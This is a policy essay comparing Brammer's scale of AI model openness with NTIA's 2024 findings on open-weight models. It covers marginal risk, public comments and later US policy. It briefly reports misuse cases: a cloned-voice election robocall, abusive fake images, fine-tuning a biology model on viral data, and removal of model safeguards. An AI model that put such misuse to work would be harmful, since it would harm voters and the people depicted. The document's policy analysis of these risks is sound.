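While Brammer was finishing her report, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required NTIA to study models with widely available weights and to consult the public. NTIA began in February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which gave people 30 days to reply. The agency received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

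The order covered "dual-use" foundation models, meaning those with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Brammer's definition has no minimum size, and some of the clearest harms NTIA found came from models too small for the order to cover.

### How NTIA used Brammer's report

NTIA cited Brammer twice by name in its request. Footnote 2 lists her report and Solaiman's paper as examples of work on the range of models, from "fully closed" ones, such as the model behind ChatGPT, to increasingly open ones that people can fine-tune with widely available computing. Footnote 14 cites only Brammer for the claim that published weights and the falling cost of fine-tuning create opportunities for malicious actors. Footnote 15 opens with "Id", legal shorthand for the source just cited,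 so NTIA also relied on her for the claim that a lack of monitoring could worsen the problems of fake intimate images and mass disinformation.

NTIA cited Solaiman and a paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University for the statement that openness comes in gradients. The scale of access is Brammer's main contribution, but NTIA used her report chiefly as a source on misuse. The request does not mention her seven levels or any of her ratings. NTIA introduced both citations of her report with "see e.g.", which offers a source as one example among others, so they don't show that the agency accepted her conclusions.

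None of the 286 endnotes in the final report names Brammer or IST. NTIA again cited Solaiman and Bommasani on gradients, and cited Seger on how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. The endnotes quote only some of the comments, so IST may still have submitted one.

IST continued to work on openness. Louie Kangeter wrote its follow-up report in June 2024, and in March 2025 the institute sent comments under its own name to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

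### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that governments should judge open models by this standard. If a fraudster can get the same help from a closed chatbot or a search engine, keeping a model's weights private does little to protect the victim but still denies researchers and small companies the use of the model.

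Most of those who raised the subject with NTIA agreed, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also agreed, though it was much more worried than they were about open biological models.

NTIA adopted a strict version of the marginal-risk test. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other technology and smaller AI models. When the government is considering restrictions, the risk must also exceed the risk from weights already in circulation, since a new rule can't recall those.

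Brammer's table lets readers compare the rating for a fully open model with the rating for the same model behind an API, but it has no column for search engines, older software or weights that someone else has already published.

Political deepfakes show how much the marginal test could change Brammer's ratings. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice, made with a proprietary voice-cloning model, discouraged them from voting in the primary. Brammer counts attacks on democratic processes as malicious use, a risk she rates low-medium for a model behind an API and high for a fully open one. Someone applying the marginal test would ask how much risk an open voice model adds when a closed one can already produce such calls. It adds some, because the company behind a closed tool can at least ban the caller, but a "high" rating would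 be hard to defend. NTIA concluded that the open models of 2024 might not make political deepfakes substantially worse.

The test doesn't always favour openness, though. NTIA also looked at AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Closed models can produce some of this material, and a closed model was used to make the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a few photographs of a real person and make as many images as they like, while a closed provider can block the request. NTIA found that open models had added to the risk already posed by closed models and earlier technology. One of its examples, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far below the order's threshold.

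A version of Brammer's table that rated marginal risk would therefore need separate rows for different kinds of misuse. Her single rating may be about right for abusive images but too high for faked political calls.

### Why today's baseline may not last

The best reply to Kapoor and Bommasani is that a comparison with current models is weak evidence about future ones, a point NTIA accepted. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence of a serious new danger might appear only after the weights are public and nobody can withdraw them.

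Some of NTIA's findings have dated in the same way. It wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but warned that this could change as models improved at multi-step reasoning. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and repeated Kapoor and colleagues' suggestion that hackers might not think open models worth the effort. That judgment looked dated two years later, when GLM-5.3 produced attacks on Firefox.

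Counting published weights as part of the baseline also creates a problem. Each release raises the baseline, and it never comes down because nobody can recall the files. Ten models in a row could each add a little risk and pass the test, although together they add a great deal. NTIA partly guarded against this by writing that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

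These objections give developers a reason to test new models for dangers that older ones did not pose, but they don't justify ignoring the baseline. A developer that doesn't compare its model with the baseline can't tell whether withholding the weights would prevent any harm, and neither can one that relies on Brammer's ratings.

### What the advocates of openness told NTIA

Brammer and the advocates agree that "open versus closed" is a poor description of AI models. The Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington, told NTIA that there was "no easy binary" and that models sit on a spectrum. Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote much the same, so holding this view doesn't show whether someone wants more openness or less.

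The Open Technology Institute wanted the government to replace "vague discussions" of risk with precise studies of marginal risk. It also thought that a healthy supply of open models would let more people learn how the technology works and build tools for needs that companies neglect. Brammer also wanted more precision, but she sought it by dividing access into finer levels, and she did not ask at each level what harm would have happened anyway.

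Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, wrote that their risks are in most cases "broadly similar to any other part of a software system" and depend on the context. Brammer's comparison with software flaws suggests that the risks differ. The abusive images support her view, since no software update protects the people in them. Hugging Face's comparison fits better when the problem is a bug in a model that a company has built into its product.

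Hugging Face and Brammer are closer on transparency. The company said that releasing training data and evaluation methods along with the weights helps outsiders find flaws and biases, and that poor documentation limits what they can learn. That fits Brammer's view that it takes work to get the benefits of openness.

GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, went furthest on policy, telling NTIA that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. It also argued that posting a file online doesn't make it widely available, because most of what people post stays obscure until a platform helps it spread. This argument exposes a weakness in Brammer's scale, which gives the same ratings to a model downloaded by a dozen people and one downloaded by millions. But platforms don't control all distribution. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a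 system in which users pass files directly to one another and no single company can remove them.

### The case for holding weights back

Other commenters shared Brammer's concern about losing control. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. Both points are correct, since monitoring lets a developer respond to attackers but doesn't keep them away. Attackers will have less reason to use monitored models as open ones improve.

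The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave a more specific warning about Evo, an open model trained on genetic data. Less than a month after its release, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final". Brammer makes the same argument about fine-tuning in general. Evo has about 7 billion parameters, so it was also below the order's threshold.

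Even so, the center wanted the government to prepare export restrictions for biologically capable models and use them if necessary, rather than impose controls immediately. Its proposal is narrower than Brammer's case for caution, which isn't tied to any particular ability.

The risk researcher Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer a model through controlled access, wait long enough for problems to appear, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged. He added that outside researchers could test a model through protected access without the developer publishing its weights. RAND, a research organisation, likewise said that structured access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less risk, though it thought open weights could help safety research and reduce market concentration.

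Barrett is probably the commenter whose position is closest to Brammer's. Both start from the fact that a release is irreversible. His proposal also covers when a developer should move from one level of access to the next, while her scale only rates the levels.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them for risks while building the capacity to respond. It chose the third option, writing that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, and also supported subsidies and research to increase their benefits.

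Under NTIA's plan, the government collects evidence, for example by auditing models and paying for outside research, and compares it with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crosses a threshold and the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit, officials can restrict access to the weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

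An appendix shows how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If building one takes a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, they would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build one using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, they would consider limiting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build one even though the materials are heavily regulated, they would restrict the models.

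This grid is only an illustration, but unlike Brammer's table, it uses categories that describe observable facts, and each combination leads to a decision. Brammer's table lists the risk of malicious use as "medium-high" for a gated download, and readers have to work out for themselves whether that is too high.

NTIA's approach depends on closed models usually gaining an ability first, which gives officials time to test them and prepare before open models catch up. NTIA calls this interval the "policymaking runway", and commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said it had shrunk from roughly 28 months for GPT-2 to eight for GPT-3.5. The 2026 measurements of three to ten months leave little time to pass a law, so the thresholds and legal powers would have to be in place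 beforehand.

### Where Brammer and NTIA differ

Brammer and NTIA both accept that nobody can undo a release, and neither proposes a general ban. Brammer treats uncertainty as a reason to raise a risk rating, while NTIA thought that banning releases would cut off the evidence needed to resolve that uncertainty, because researchers learn about open models by using them. Brammer's approach is safer if a single release could cause a catastrophe, but NTIA's has fewer drawbacks if the likely harms are smaller and the government can respond to them.

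Brammer and NTIA also disagree about how well the benefits are understood. Brammer writes that they are "generally well understood" and that the specific risks are much less so, which is why she concentrates on risk. NTIA found both uncertain. It expected open weights to help small companies build products, partly because a closed provider can cut off a start-up that threatens its own business. But it doubted that they would much increase competition among developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is.

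Brammer accepts that openness can prevent a monopoly, but NTIA is more sceptical. Its doubts have proved only partly correct. Open-weight developers have since come within months of the leading closed models, but they are mostly large or well-funded companies, which is consistent with NTIA's argument about computing power.

### US policy since the inquiry

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, six months after NTIA reported. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, favoured openness more strongly than NTIA had. It treated the release of weights as the developer's decision and said the government should encourage open models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. Washington's rejection of a ban in 2026 was consistent with that plan.

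Some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended is happening. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA expected to test leading models, became CAISI in 2025 and has since evaluated three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, and one of its worries was that rivals would use American weights for military purposes. It also warned that if other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. A Chinese company now makes the best open model, so an American limit on releases would leave the most capable open weights available to anyone.
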